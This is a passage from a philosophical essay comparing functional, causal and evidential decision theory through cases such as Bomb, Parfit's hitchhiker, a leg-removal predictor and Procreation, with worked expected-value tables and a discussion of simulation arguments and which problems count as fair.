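Heighn gives the same limit, expressed as $100 trillion trillion. If the agent values her life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs her a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar on average. But by the time she chooses, she can see the bomb, so she is comparing a loss of $10 million with a loss of $100.

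### Whether the principle begs the question

Demski replied, in a comment on a draft of MacAskill's post, that what maximises utility is the point in dispute. A follower of FDT could say that CDT and EDT are the theories that fail in Bomb, because they do worse by the probabilities that define the problem. Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and lost. It was still a good bet, even though she now knows she lost.

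He also points out that Bomb needs those starting probabilities. If the description included only a box that kills and a box that costs $100, the problem would be the same as before for CDT and EDT. It would be radically different for FDT, which would recommend Right because no predictor would have responded to the agent's policy.

Demski describes the disagreement using game theory, which represents a game as a tree of successive moves. A plan is *subgame-optimal* if it is the best plan from every point in the tree onwards, including points that someone following the plan will rarely reach. CDT's advice in Bomb meets this requirement, but the theories Demski favours do not impose it. Guaranteed Payoffs is the same requirement applied to a last move, when the agent has nothing left to learn.

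Heighn tries to keep the principle but apply it earlier, when the agent's decision first takes place in the predictor's head. At that point, taking Left virtually guarantees that she lives for free. This changes the principle, though, because MacAskill's version is about what an agent knows when she chooses, and the agent looking at the bomb already knows that it is in Left.

The comparison with the gambler is also imperfect, because the gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right. A sceptic makes this point in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn's 2021 reply to MacAskill. Calling Left a good gamble would make sense if the agent had to pick a box before looking and couldn't change her mind, but she looks before she chooses.

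According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), the debate has reached an impasse. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog regard this kind of recommendation as a decisive objection to FDT, while FDT's defenders insist that it makes sense. Demski's reply helps explain the impasse, since Guaranteed Payoffs seems obviously true to anyone who already judges acts ex post but simply denies FDT in the eyes of anyone who judges them ex ante. To make progress, we need cases where the principle gives advice that its own supporters might find uncomfortable.

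### Cases where breaking it looks sensible

Vaniver, a commenter on MacAskill's post, describes one such case. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against her $1. If she loses, she can pay or back out. If she wins, the predictor pays her only if it expected that she would have paid after losing. Nothing else in her life depends on the bet. She calls heads, and the coin lands tails.

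She is now certain that paying will cost her $1 and backing out nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should back out. But someone who backs out when she loses can't collect when she wins, at least if the predictor predicts her choice correctly, so the bet is worth nothing to her. Someone who would pay when she loses wins $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, for an average gain of 50 cents.

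The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability *a* about both people who pay and people who back out, paying is worth *a* − 0.5 dollars per bet and backing out is worth 1 − *a* dollars, so paying is the better policy when *a* exceeds 0.75. The case tests the principle only if the agent faces the bet once and the predictor judges her by something other than her record. If she expected more bets and wanted a good record for them, CDT could recommend paying too.

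**Parfit's hitchhiker**, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is better known. A man is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot make him pay. They reach the town, and he stands at a cash machine, certain that paying will cost him $1,000 and that walking away will cost him nothing.

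Guaranteed Payoffs appears to imply that he should walk away without paying. But the driver would probably have left him to die if he were the sort of man who would do that. Several commenters on MacAskill's post treat this as a counterexample to the principle. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog both still accept it. MacAskill thinks it can be best here to be the sort of person who would not do the best act. Bentham's Bulldog says he thinks paying is irrational, although he would want to bind himself in advance to doing it.

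I think most people would say the man should pay, but much of that reaction may have nothing to do with decision theory. He gave his word, the driver saved his life, and she will be $1,000 better off. If keeping his word matters more to him than $1,000, paying has the higher payoff, and he should pay according to Guaranteed Payoffs. The case is evidence against the principle only if he cares nothing for the driver or his promise and will never see her again. It is much less obvious that such a man has a reason to pay, so the case supports FDT less than its popularity suggests. The coin bet has a milder form of the same problem, since people tend to feel they ought to settle their bets.

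Another commenter gives an example that doesn't involve promises or gratitude. If a country will always do what is best for it from now on, it won't retaliate after a nuclear attack, because by then retaliation does no good. An enemy who knows this has less reason not to attack. A policy of retaliating may therefore be valuable, but carrying it out would kill millions of people for nothing, and many supporters of deterrence would be horrified if anyone did. So our reactions to breaking Guaranteed Payoffs seem to depend a good deal on how much harm it does.

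### Complaints about Bomb

Bomb may be a poor test of the principle for reasons of its own. MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees, as a commenter on his post notes, and FDT's advice depends on it. There are three policies to compare: always taking Left, always taking Right, and taking Left unless it contains a bomb. Their approximate expected losses are:

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb in Left | Simulated agent sees Left empty |
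|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* |
| Always Right | $100 | $100 |
| Left unless it contains a bomb | $100 | 10⁻²⁴ × $100 |

If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the flexible policy is best. It leads her to take Left, so the predictor doesn't place a bomb. In the one case in a trillion trillion where there is a bomb anyway, the real agent pays $100 and lives. FDT then gives the same advice as everyone else. It recommends burning only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too, because then the flexible policy leads her to take Right and the predictor places the bomb.

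Readers have also doubted that an honest note is compatible with the stated error rate. The predictor seems unable to write the note until she has simulated someone reading it, and unable to run that simulation without the note. One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argued that a predictor who always left an honest note couldn't achieve an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, but withdrew the analysis after realizing they had misread how the case describes the predictor's accuracy.

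The July 2026 reply that proposed pragmatic FDT describes a workable procedure in which the predictor simulates the agent looking at a bomb and a note that predicts Right. The predictor then leaves the bomb and the note if the simulated agent takes Right, and leaves neither if she takes Left. Every note therefore matches what the predictor actually predicted, and someone who would take Left finds one only if the simulation goes wrong, which can be as rare as we like.

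The predictor's error rate can't hold for every conceivable person, because someone who takes Left when there is a note and Right when there isn't would make the predictor wrong every time. But without a note, she would be paying $100 to avoid an empty box, and the Bomb case doesn't have to cover people like her.

Even if an honest note is possible, the agent may have no good reason to believe this one. A commenter on Heighn's first debate post argues that the note is much more likely to be false than such a reliable predictor is to have made a mistake. Suppose an agent was sure all along that she would choose Left, and so initially gave a real bomb a probability of 10⁻²⁴. If she gave a false note even one chance in a billion, then after reading the note she should think it a million billion times more likely that the note is false than that there is a bomb. She isn't certain of the payoffs,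 so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, and CDT also recommends Left.

However, the boxes are open, so she can see the bomb. The sceptic in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* thinks she should then doubt what she has heard about the predictor, since an error rate of one in a trillion trillion is much harder to believe than a bomb in a box. Such doubt can change FDT's advice too. If she values her life at $10 million, Left is the better policy only if she expects an error rate below one in 100,000. If she started out with more than a slight doubt about the predictor, all three theories would recommend Right.

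The stakes may also distort our judgement. A commenter on MacAskill's post imagines a button that gives you $100 but has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning you to death. He expects most people wouldn't press it, and their reluctance has nothing to do with FDT. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT still recommends Left, so an agent who sees the fine there knowingly loses $900 more than she would by taking Right. Her choice violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly as choosing the bomb does, but it seems eccentric rather than insane.

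The leg-removal case avoids most of these complaints. The predictor simulates a woman who is awake on the day of the cutting, and the real woman is in the same position, so there is no doubt about what the simulated woman sees. She doesn't need a note, because she can infer what the predictor did from being awake. Nor does she have any reason to doubt its accuracy, since a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time would still wake about eight million people if all eight billion sleepers would keep their legs. The complaint about stakes still partly applies, because losing a leg is gruesome, but the case doesn't combine that horror with a probability too small to grasp.

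It also deprives FDT of a defence that works quite well for Bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* stresses that people who would take Left virtually never find a bomb there. In the leg-removal case, a follower of FDT has a 99.9% chance of waking and having to cut off her leg. A defender therefore has to argue that the injury is worth accepting because a life without the leg is better than never waking, and can't dismiss it as a freak accident under a policy that almost always turns out well.

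### Bomb as extortion

The July 2026 reply also treats Bomb as a case of extortion. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. The company can pay, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and lose the data, which corresponds to taking Left with the bomb in it. Refusal also harms the criminal, for example by wasting his hack and drawing police attention. So he first predicts what the company will do and attacks only if he expects it to pay.

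A company that follows CDT pays once the attack has happened, which makes it a good target. A company that follows FDT refuses, so the criminal almost always leaves it alone. Once in a trillion trillion times, he wrongly expects it to pay, attacks, and leaves his note, and the company refuses and takes the loss. On this reading, the loss comes from a policy that benefits the company in almost every other case. Game theorists are used to strategies that lose in some branches of a game and gain in others, and the reply argues that FDT's advice in Bomb should seem no stranger. It doesn't claim that the meaning of "rational" settles whether to judge the policy or the branch.

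All this adds to Bomb is a loss to the criminal when a victim refuses. That loss gives the predictor a motive, which the original lacks, and makes taking Left look like the familiar policy of not giving in to threats, but it doesn't change the agent's calculation. The numbers fit a kinder motive equally well. A commenter on Heighn's first debate post describes the predictor as doing its best *not* to kill anyone, since it puts the bomb where it expects nobody to go.

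The comparison may also bring in reasons that Bomb was meant to exclude. A real company that refuses to pay may discourage the next criminal, and CDT counts that as a benefit of refusing. MacAskill's agent is alone in the universe and the predictor is dead, so she has nobody to discourage. If this were the last attack the company could ever face, and refusing really would lose its data, paying $100 would look much more sensible. Schwarz's blackmail case raises the same issue.

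Extortion is a worse model for the leg-removal case. A company with a policy of refusing extortion demands does well because the criminal stays away, but a woman with a policy of refusing to cut off her leg stays asleep. FDT therefore recommends refusing the extortionist but cutting off the leg. The leg predictor is more like a lender who deals only with people who will repay, except that the predictor gains nothing when she cuts off her leg.

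### Whether the hitchhiker differs from the leg-cutter

All four cases ask the agent to accept a loss that she could avoid, when she knows that accepting it will do no further good. They differ in whether the predictor has already benefited her, and in how often people with the recommended policy face the loss:

| Case | What the agent gives up | Benefit already received | How often the policy leads to the loss |
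|---|---|---|---|
| Coin bet | $1 | None | Half the time |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | Rescue from the desert | Whenever the driver reads him correctly |
| Leg removal | A leg | Waking up | 99.9% of the time |
| Bomb | Her life | None | Once in a trillion trillion times |

The sceptic who commented on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* would pay the driver but take Right in Bomb. One of his reasons is that the hitchhiker has received his life and pays far less than it is worth, while the agent in Bomb gives up her life and has received nothing. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the leg-cutter's case like the hitchhiker's. She has received her waking life, which even without the leg is worth more to her than staying asleep. Anyone who pays the driver for this reason therefore seems to have a reason to cut off the leg.

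The same limit on the cost as a share of the benefit also applies to both cases, and it depends on how well the predictor tells the two kinds of people apart. If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, his cost is 0.1% of the benefit. The woman's is 40%, so she needs a predictor that is better at telling them apart than his has to be, but hers is easily good enough.

Another commenter on the same post gives an example in which the possible harm is death. You borrow $1,000 from Bob and will owe him $1,100 in a year. Bob doesn't trust the courts, so you agree to have a device in your body that will kill you if you don't repay. This could be a good arrangement, since you expect to repay and live. In a second version, instead of a device, Bob relies on psychologists who can tell how you would choose in any situation. He lends only to people who would repay him even in the very unlikely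 event that they needed the $1,100 to save their lives.

The commenter thinks it could be to your advantage to be such a person. The sceptic disagrees, because "pay up or die" is different from "pay up and die". In the unlucky event, the borrower dies under both arrangements, but the device leaves her no way to survive, while in the second version she could keep the money and live. Guaranteed Payoffs is about this difference. It allows an agent to remove her own options in advance, but not to act as though she had removed options she still has.

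We can test whether our reactions to the hitchhiker and the leg-cutter depend on what each person loses by swapping their losses. Suppose the predictor wakes only people who will burn $1,000 in cash thirty years later. Burning the money seems no stranger than paying a driver you care nothing about. Now suppose the driver rescues only people who will saw off a leg when they reach town, though she has no use for the leg. The hitchhiker's choice seems as crazy as the original leg-cutter's. Our reaction changes with the loss, although the structure of the choice stays the same.

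The size of the loss is a poor basis for treating the cases differently, because both sums already include it. The ex ante sum subtracts the value of the leg and still favours cutting, and the ex post sum would favour keeping even if only a dollar were at stake. Once we set aside promises and gratitude, Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that was supposed to save the woman's leg, also implies that the hitchhiker should keep his money, as Bentham's Bulldog accepts. Anyone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay but the woman should keep her leg has to reject Guaranteed Payoffs and find another principle, one that specifies how large a pointless loss can be before it is irrational to accept it.

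## Whether the agent can rule out being the predictor's simulation

The argument for keeping the leg assumes that the woman is certain she is awake. In the sleep version, though, the predictor chooses whom to wake by simulating each sleeper's later decision. A detailed enough simulation would also seem to remember waking thirty years ago and would be looking at a saw.

Defenders of FDT use this fact in two ways that are easy to confuse. Heighn argues that the woman's procedure also makes the decision in the predictor's head, so its output still bears on whether she wakes. I'll call this the *two-runs reply*. Others give the *simulation reply*, that she might be the simulation herself. A woman who accepts the two-runs reply can be sure she is real and still cut. The simulation reply works only if she doubts that she is real, but it doesn't depend on FDT.

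### The decision made twice

In his reply to Heighn, omnizoid said that a person decides only once she exists, but he also granted that her decisions influence whether she exists. Presumably he meant that the predictor responds to what she is going to decide. He can't have meant that her decisions cause her existence, since a later event would then have to cause an earlier one.

Omnizoid's way of talking is more natural. If a chess player's rival works out her next move a week early, she still makes the move only once, at the board. But Heighn can give up the word "decision". The two-runs reply requires only that when the woman considers keeping her leg, she should suppose that the earlier run came out the same way. We can't tell from the order of events whether she should suppose this.

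A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagines being a program that plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. One program is in a red room and the other is in a blue room, and their programming languages differ only in that capital and small letters are swapped. If "red" and "blue" are swapped throughout the record of the computation that leads one program to cooperate, the result is a valid record of the other cooperating. Each program can therefore work out that they will choose alike, even though it knows which room it is in.

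The woman and her simulation are less alike than the twins, because the best act is different for each of them. If they could tell which was which, the best policy would be to cut when simulated and keep the leg when awake. With the same utilities as before, that policy is worth 0.999 × 100 = 99.9, against 59.94 for cutting both times. But the predictor would be wrong about nearly everyone who followed this policy. A predictor that is 99.9% accurate about such people has to give the simulation the same information as the real woman, so one output of her procedure determines what she does in both runs.

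### How likely she is to be the simulation

A commenter on omnizoid's second reply thought omnizoid's argument depends on whether someone can be mistaken about her own existence. On this view, the argument works if she can be certain that she is real, but fails if she values existing in the real world and might be part of the simulation used to decide whether to create her.

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation per sleeper, covering only the moments before the choice. The simulated woman has experiences just like the real one's and always chooses as the real one would. The errors come from a faulty alarm, which rings for 99.9% of the people who cut in the simulation and 0.1% of those who don't.

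The woman can then count the expected number of people in exactly her position:

probability of being the simulation = expected number of simulated women ÷ expected number of women, simulated and real

| What she will do | Simulated women | Real women, on average | Probability that she is the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her leg | 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Cut it off | 1 | 0.999 | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

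This way of counting follows the *self-indication assumption*, which weights each possibility by how many observers in it are in one's own situation. A rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, keeps each possible world's probability unchanged and divides it equally among those observers. For a single sleeper, it gives 99.95% and 50.05% in the first two rows, so the choice of rule makes little difference.

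Suppose she follows CDT and cares about the real woman as much as she would about herself. If she is the simulation, cutting raises the real woman's chance of waking by 99.8 percentage points. If she is the real woman, cutting costs her 40. A woman who expects to cut should expect the real woman to cut too, which makes waking worth 60. Her expected gain from cutting is

0.5 × 0.998 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 ≈ 10

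A woman who expects to keep her leg is almost certainly the simulation, and thinks the real woman would wake to a life worth 100. Her expected gain from cutting is

0.999 × 0.998 × 100 − 0.001 × 40 ≈ 99.7

So CDT recommends cutting in both cases. EDT does too, because the expected value is now almost 60 given cutting and about 0.2 given keeping. Running more simulations wouldn't change this. If the predictor ran a thousand and acted on one picked at random, she would be far more likely to be a simulation, but each simulation would have only a one in a thousand chance of being picked.

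It is strange for a defender of FDT to want the simulation reply to work, because all three theories would then recommend cutting and the case would give no reason to prefer FDT.

The simulation reply doesn't always agree with FDT either. Suppose losing the leg takes away 60 units instead of 40. FDT still favours cutting, by 39.96 to 0.1. For a follower of CDT who expects to cut, the expected gain from cutting is now 0.5 × 0.998 × 40 − 0.5 × 60, or about −10, so she should keep her leg. But if she comes to expect to keep it, she is almost certainly the simulation and should cut, so she has no plan she can settle on under CDT.

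### What the simulation would have to feel and want

Bentham's Bulldog had heard the simulation reply from many defenders of FDT, and gives two answers. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the woman knows she isn't the simulation, because she is conscious. Second, decision theory usually assumes a self-interested agent, so if she is the simulation, she has no reason to help the woman outside.

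The answer about self-interest holds no matter how likely she is to be the simulation. A simulation that stops after the choice gains nothing when the real woman wakes. So a self-interested woman has something at stake only if she is real, and in that case cutting leaves her 40 worse off.

A trace of goodwill would be enough to reverse this for a woman who knew she was the simulation, since a simulation loses nothing by cutting. But a woman who expects to cut has an even chance of being real, so with the original loss of 40, she has to care about the real woman at least two-thirds as much as about herself before cutting is worth the risk.

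Doubts about whether simulations are conscious have the same effect. If she gives simulations only a 50% chance of having experiences, and expects to cut, her probability of being one falls to about a third. The expected gain from cutting is then 0.33 × 0.998 × 60 − 0.67 × 40, or about −7, even if she cares about the real woman as much as about herself. For cutting to break even, she would have to be about two-thirds confident that simulations are conscious, and more confident if she cares less about the real woman than about herself.

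Some readers deny that Bentham's Bulldog can stipulate an unconscious simulation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argues that if the woman can tell that she is conscious and the simulation is not, this difference influences her decision, so the simulation is a bad predictor. Another says the stipulation amounts to denying that predictors are possible.

This is right about one version of the case. Suppose the real woman reasons "I'm conscious, so I'm real, so I'll keep my leg", while the simulation lacks the first step and cuts. The predictor will wake her, wrongly predicting that she will cut. It will make the same mistake about everyone who reasons like her, which contradicts its stated accuracy.

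But an unconscious program could run through the same steps, including the one about being conscious, which would be false in its case, and correctly predict "keep". The real woman's reasoning would still be sound, because she is conscious, and the program would contain nobody to mislead. So the stipulation is compatible with accurate prediction, provided an unconscious program can reproduce everything a person would think and do.

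Whether the agent can rule out being the simulation is a disputed question in the philosophy of mind. A commenter on omnizoid's second reply points out that the simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. The standard arguments against zombies concern exact physical duplicates of people, and a computer simulation isn't one. So someone could think that a physical duplicate of the woman must be conscious but doubt that a program modelling her is.

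If unconscious simulations are possible, the simulation reply fails in any case where the predictor uses one. The two-runs reply still works. If a woman would conclude from her own consciousness that she is real and should keep her leg, the program outputs "keep," and she almost certainly never wakes to reason that way. A sealed certificate or other proof that she is real would make no difference for the same reason, since an accurate simulation would include it. But if only the real woman saw the certificate, FDT would allow her to treat the two situations differently and keep her leg.

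The commenter with the zombie example was answering someone who had used the simulation reply to argue *against* cutting, and who called the argument plausible but didn't believe it. The argument is that the predictor has to simulate you to predict you, so you will exist whatever you choose and don't need to give up your legs to make sure of it. But the predictor simulates people whether or not they cut, and those who cut almost always get a real life too. The argument works only for someone who wants to exist at all, however briefly, and gives no weight to any further life.

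### Predictors that do not simulate

The same argument assumes that prediction always requires simulation, which seems too strong. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker predicts the man's choice by reading his face, and nobody supposes that this creates a second conscious man in her head. People predict each other's choices from habits and past behaviour without going through each other's experiences. Perhaps predicting a choice thirty years away with 99.9% accuracy would require a full simulation, but the predictor only has to get one yes-or-no answer right, and that may require far less than simulating a whole mind.

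If the predictor uses a method like this, it creates no simulated woman, so the agent can't be one. She can be as certain that she is awake as anyone ever is, and the simulation reply gives her no reason to cut, though the two-runs reply still may. If the predictor studies her decision procedure and deduces its output, FDT treats the prediction as depending on that output, even though nothing with her experiences has run. If the predictor relies on a gene, FDT recommends keeping the leg, as before.

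A defender who relies on the simulation reply must therefore say that the woman should cut off her leg if the predictor simulates her in full, but keep it if the predictor deduces the same answer with the same accuracy. This advice depends on the predictor's method even more than FDT's does.

### Whether the dispute is about values

Comments on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* discuss a wider form of the question of whether a simulation should care about the real woman. One commenter suggests that the two sides have different preferences, with a follower of "FDT" valuing all copies of herself equally and a follower of "CDT" having *indexical* values, meaning that she cares only about the copy she finds herself to be. The quotation marks are the commenter's. The commenter accepts that your values are strictly separate from your decision theory, but thinks this difference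 in values reproduces how people say the theories behave. If so, the argument over which theory is more rational is mostly about words.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, called this a fair point and thought it explained why many people find UDT counterintuitive. He disagreed that the dispute is mostly verbal, and pointed out that UDT doesn't require equal concern for every copy. An agent can value some copies more than others, but she has to fix those values for good, whatever she observes. Indexical values do change with what the agent observes. Humans seem to have such values, and Dai considers what to do about this a big open problem. He thinks it's unsatisfactory to tell people with indexical values to use CDT, because anyone who could modify herself would have an incentive to get rid of both those values and CDT.

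A commenter on the LessWrong copy gives a small example of the change. A selfish follower of CDT is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the copies will choose between one scoop of ice cream for herself and two scoops for the other copy. Before the copying, she wants the chooser to pick the two scoops, since she might be either copy. Once she learns that she is the chooser, she takes the single scoop.

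Heighn rejected the suggestion entirely and was surprised that Dai saw any merit in it. Heighn argued that FDT doesn't value anything, because an agent's values come from her utility function. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin may care nothing for the twin and only want to go home as soon as possible. FDT still recommends cooperating, because the twin will make the same decision and the agent's sentence depends on what the twin does. The first commenter replied that the prisoner's dilemma is a stronger case for FDT, and that the suggestion was about cases such as Bomb and the transparent Newcomb problem, where one copy makes itself worse off to benefit the others.

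The leg-removal case doesn't fit that description very well. By the time the real woman picks up the saw, the simulation has long since ended, so no other copy is waiting to benefit. The woman who would have stayed asleep is the same woman in a different outcome, not another copy. Even someone who cared equally about every actual and possible version of herself would keep her leg if she followed CDT, because cutting wouldn't cause any of them to wake. Her concern for them would give her a reason to cut only if she also treated the prediction as depending on her choice, and CDT and FDT disagree about whether she should.

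Her values do affect how she responds to learning that she is awake. If she keeps weighing waking and not waking by their starting probabilities, as UDT requires, she acts on the ex ante sum. If she now cares only about how the life she is living goes, she acts on the ex post sum. The suggestion therefore shifts the dispute to whether her concern should narrow in this way when she learns that she is awake.

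A critic of FDT could deny that this is a change in values. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home because the sky is clear still cares about staying dry. The woman still wants a good life, as she did before she fell asleep, but she now knows she is no longer at risk of missing it by staying asleep.

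## Whether it is fair to judge a theory by what the predictor pays

Defenders of FDT often argue that it is the better theory of rational choice because people who follow it end up better off than people who follow CDT or EDT. The leg-removal case looks like a good example. A follower of FDT almost always wakes to a life worth 60, while followers of the other two theories almost always stay asleep. If decision theory is about getting what you want, it seems odd to prefer a theory whose followers almost always get nothing.

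This argument from success is older than FDT. In the opaque Newcomb problem, followers of EDT usually leave with the large prize and followers of CDT with the small one. So a follower of EDT can taunt a follower of CDT by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended CDT in 1978, argued instead that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays generously for irrational choices, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis took a similar line in 1981, in a paper named after the taunt, "Why Ain'cha Rich?" James Joyce later imagined how Rachel, who follows CDT, would answer Irene, who is rich because she is the type to turn down the smaller sum. Rachel can admit that she envies Irene's options and would like to be her type, since Irene had a million dollars waiting for her. But she doesn't envy Irene's choice, because no million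 was waiting for Rachel and the smaller sum was the most she could get.

This answer fits the leg-removal case even better. Most sleepers who would keep their leg never wake, so they have no options and never act on any theory's advice about it. The few who wake by mistake do act on CDT's advice, and they get the best outcome anyone gets.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) distinguishes two meanings of the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor may pay for a choice that happens to be irrational, or it may pay people for being irrational. The second is false of Newcomb's problem, since someone who takes both boxes out of superstition still finds box A empty. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as making only the first claim, and thinks that anyone who agrees with them should simply accept that rational people do worse in this problem.

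Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor doesn't punish rational people, only people who take both boxes. They also think that "the problem rewards irrationality" explains a theory's success well only if we have other grounds for thinking the theory bad. For example, people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet do well with a predictor who favours that rule and badly nearly everywhere else. The smoking lesion counts against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any similar case counts against FDT, though anyone who finds its advice in Bomb absurd will disagree.

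Success in a single case proves little. As Greene observes, EDT's followers don't get rich when the boxes are transparent, so followers of some third theory could taunt them in the same way. And in the leg-removal case, followers of the alphabetical rule wake as reliably as followers of FDT, because "cut" comes before "keep" in the alphabet. If success is evidence for a theory, it has to be success across a wide range of problems, and someone has to decide which problems count.

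### What the predictor rewards

A predictor might reward an act, a disposition to act, or allegiance to a theory. To reward the act, it would wait until a woman had cut off her leg and then pay her. If the payment were worth more to her than the leg, CDT, EDT and FDT would all recommend cutting it off. When payments depend only on what people have already done, nobody can expect to do better than a follower of CDT, because the acts cause the payments and CDT takes into account everything an act causes.

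In the leg-removal case, the predictor rewards the disposition to cut. It pays in advance, to anyone it expects to cut, whether she will do so because FDT recommends it, because she swore an oath, or because she picks options by alphabetical order.

A demon who tortures followers of FDT punishes people for the theory they follow. Omnizoid lists several characters who reward or punish people this way, including a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and gangs who beat up followers of FDT. Bentham's Bulldog adds a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. The victims can't escape by choosing differently, since a follower of FDT suffers even if she makes every choice a follower of CDT would make.

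Omnizoid thinks these examples prove that being rational doesn't always benefit the agent, and that even followers of FDT have to admit this. A commenter on omnizoid's second reply answered by pointing to Yudkowsky's earlier work on **decision-determined problems**, whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on the theory or reasoning behind it.

To apply this test, we can write out the problem as a procedure for working out what each person gets. The problem is decision-determined if no step uses any fact about her except what she does or would do in that problem. The procedure may include chance, so the predictor can make mistakes. The leg-removal case needs three steps:

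1. Find out whether she would cut off her leg thirty years after waking.
2. Wake her with probability 0.999 if she would, and with probability 0.001 if she wouldn't.
3. If she wakes, let her choose when the time comes. She gets 60 for cutting and 100 for keeping her leg. If she never wakes, she gets 0.

None of these steps mentions a theory, so the case passes. The case of the torturing demon fails because his first step is to find out which theory she follows. Newcomb's problem also fails in the version the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, where the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects someone to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes one box because of a coin toss therefore gets nothing, even though someone who takes it after careful thought gets a fortune.

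So a defender of FDT has a principled reason to disregard the demon, but that reason doesn't let her disregard the leg predictor. If the leg predictor case is a problem for FDT, she needs another answer to it. By the same test, critics can't treat the leg predictor as another demon that targets people for the theory they follow, because it would also wake a follower of CDT who was going to cut.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar test. They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They grant that no theory does best in every problem, since someone can always punish people for following a given theory. They claim that FDT appears to do better than its rivals in fair problems, and say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem where it does worse.

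It isn't obvious what counts as behaviour in the problem at hand. Yudkowsky's original definition allowed the procedure to use only choices that the person definitely faces. Most sleepers who would keep their legs never wake to face the choice, so by that definition the leg-removal case isn't decision-determined. Nor is Parfit's hitchhiker, because a man left in the desert never reaches the cash machine. Schwarz quotes the phrase "actual and counterfactual behavior" from a draft of the FDT paper, and that wording includes both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably still mean this, because they count it in FDT's favour that its followers do well against blackmailers, and those followers rarely receive a blackmail letter to respond to.

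Some problems that seem unfair also pass the test, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses and other people might not. Similarly, in the legs case, a predictor could wake only people who will do the opposite of what the copy does. Fiona would then stay asleep whatever FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a matching problem built around a copy of Carl, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general.

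Bentham's Bulldog argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair. He imagines a predictor who puts a million dollars in a box for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing for people who would take one. Followers of CDT would get rich, because they take both boxes. He thinks this is no more unfair than Newcomb's problem, which also ties money to how people decide. A defender of FDT can reply that this predictor pays people in one problem for their choices in another.

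That reply depends on where one problem ends and the next begins. If Fiona knew that she would meet both predictors, she could treat them as one problem. Being someone who takes both boxes would get her a million dollars from the second predictor, while taking one box would get her at most $2,000 from the first. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, and she would get the million too.

Another commenter raised the same possibility about omnizoid's demon with the billion dollars. If the demon works out which theory people follow by simulating what they do in problems like Newcomb's, followers of FDT should take both boxes and collect the money. Omnizoid replied that the demon is omniscient, so this wouldn't fool him. On that reading, the demon clearly rewards allegiance to a theory, which makes him a poor comparison for the leg predictor, whose reward doesn't depend on why anyone cuts.

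### Procreation and its repair

Procreation, Schwarz's precursor to the leg-removal case, is harder to classify. FDT recommends that a man have children who will make him miserable, because his father seems to have followed FDT too and probably would not have had him if FDT had not recommended it. A man who follows CDT and has the same kind of father has no children and lives happily. Followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

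Heighn objects that the case punishes people for following FDT, not for what they decide. Since the father follows FDT, a son who also follows it can't do better than have children. Heighn tries to show how easily a case can be rigged this way by making the father follow CDT instead. In that version, supposedly, followers of FDT live happily without children and followers of CDT never exist.

The mirror case doesn't work. A father who follows CDT will normally have no children, whatever theory a son of his would have followed, so neither kind of son exists. If the father has a son by mistake, the son stays childless and happy on either theory, so the two theories tie.

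The repaired version, which Heighn calls Procreation\*, is better. Here the man knows that his father followed the same theory as he does, whichever theory that is. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and not existing 0, and that fathers act as their theory recommends 99% of the time. The expected values for the sons are:

| Case | Son who follows FDT | Son who follows CDT |
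|---|---|---|
| Procreation (father follows FDT) | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.99 × 100 = 99 |
| Procreation\* (father follows the son's theory) | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |

The repair changes the result by giving the follower of CDT a father who probably won't have children, so the follower of CDT will probably never be born. It leaves the follower of FDT no better or worse off than before.

Omnizoid's answer to the charge of unfairness was that followers of FDT could do better in the original case by following CDT. Heighn replied that following CDT wasn't one of the options, because the choice was whether to have children. Omnizoid agreed that this was the choice, but maintained that it is rational to choose as CDT recommends, and that people who take his advice end up happy while those who take Heighn's end up miserable.

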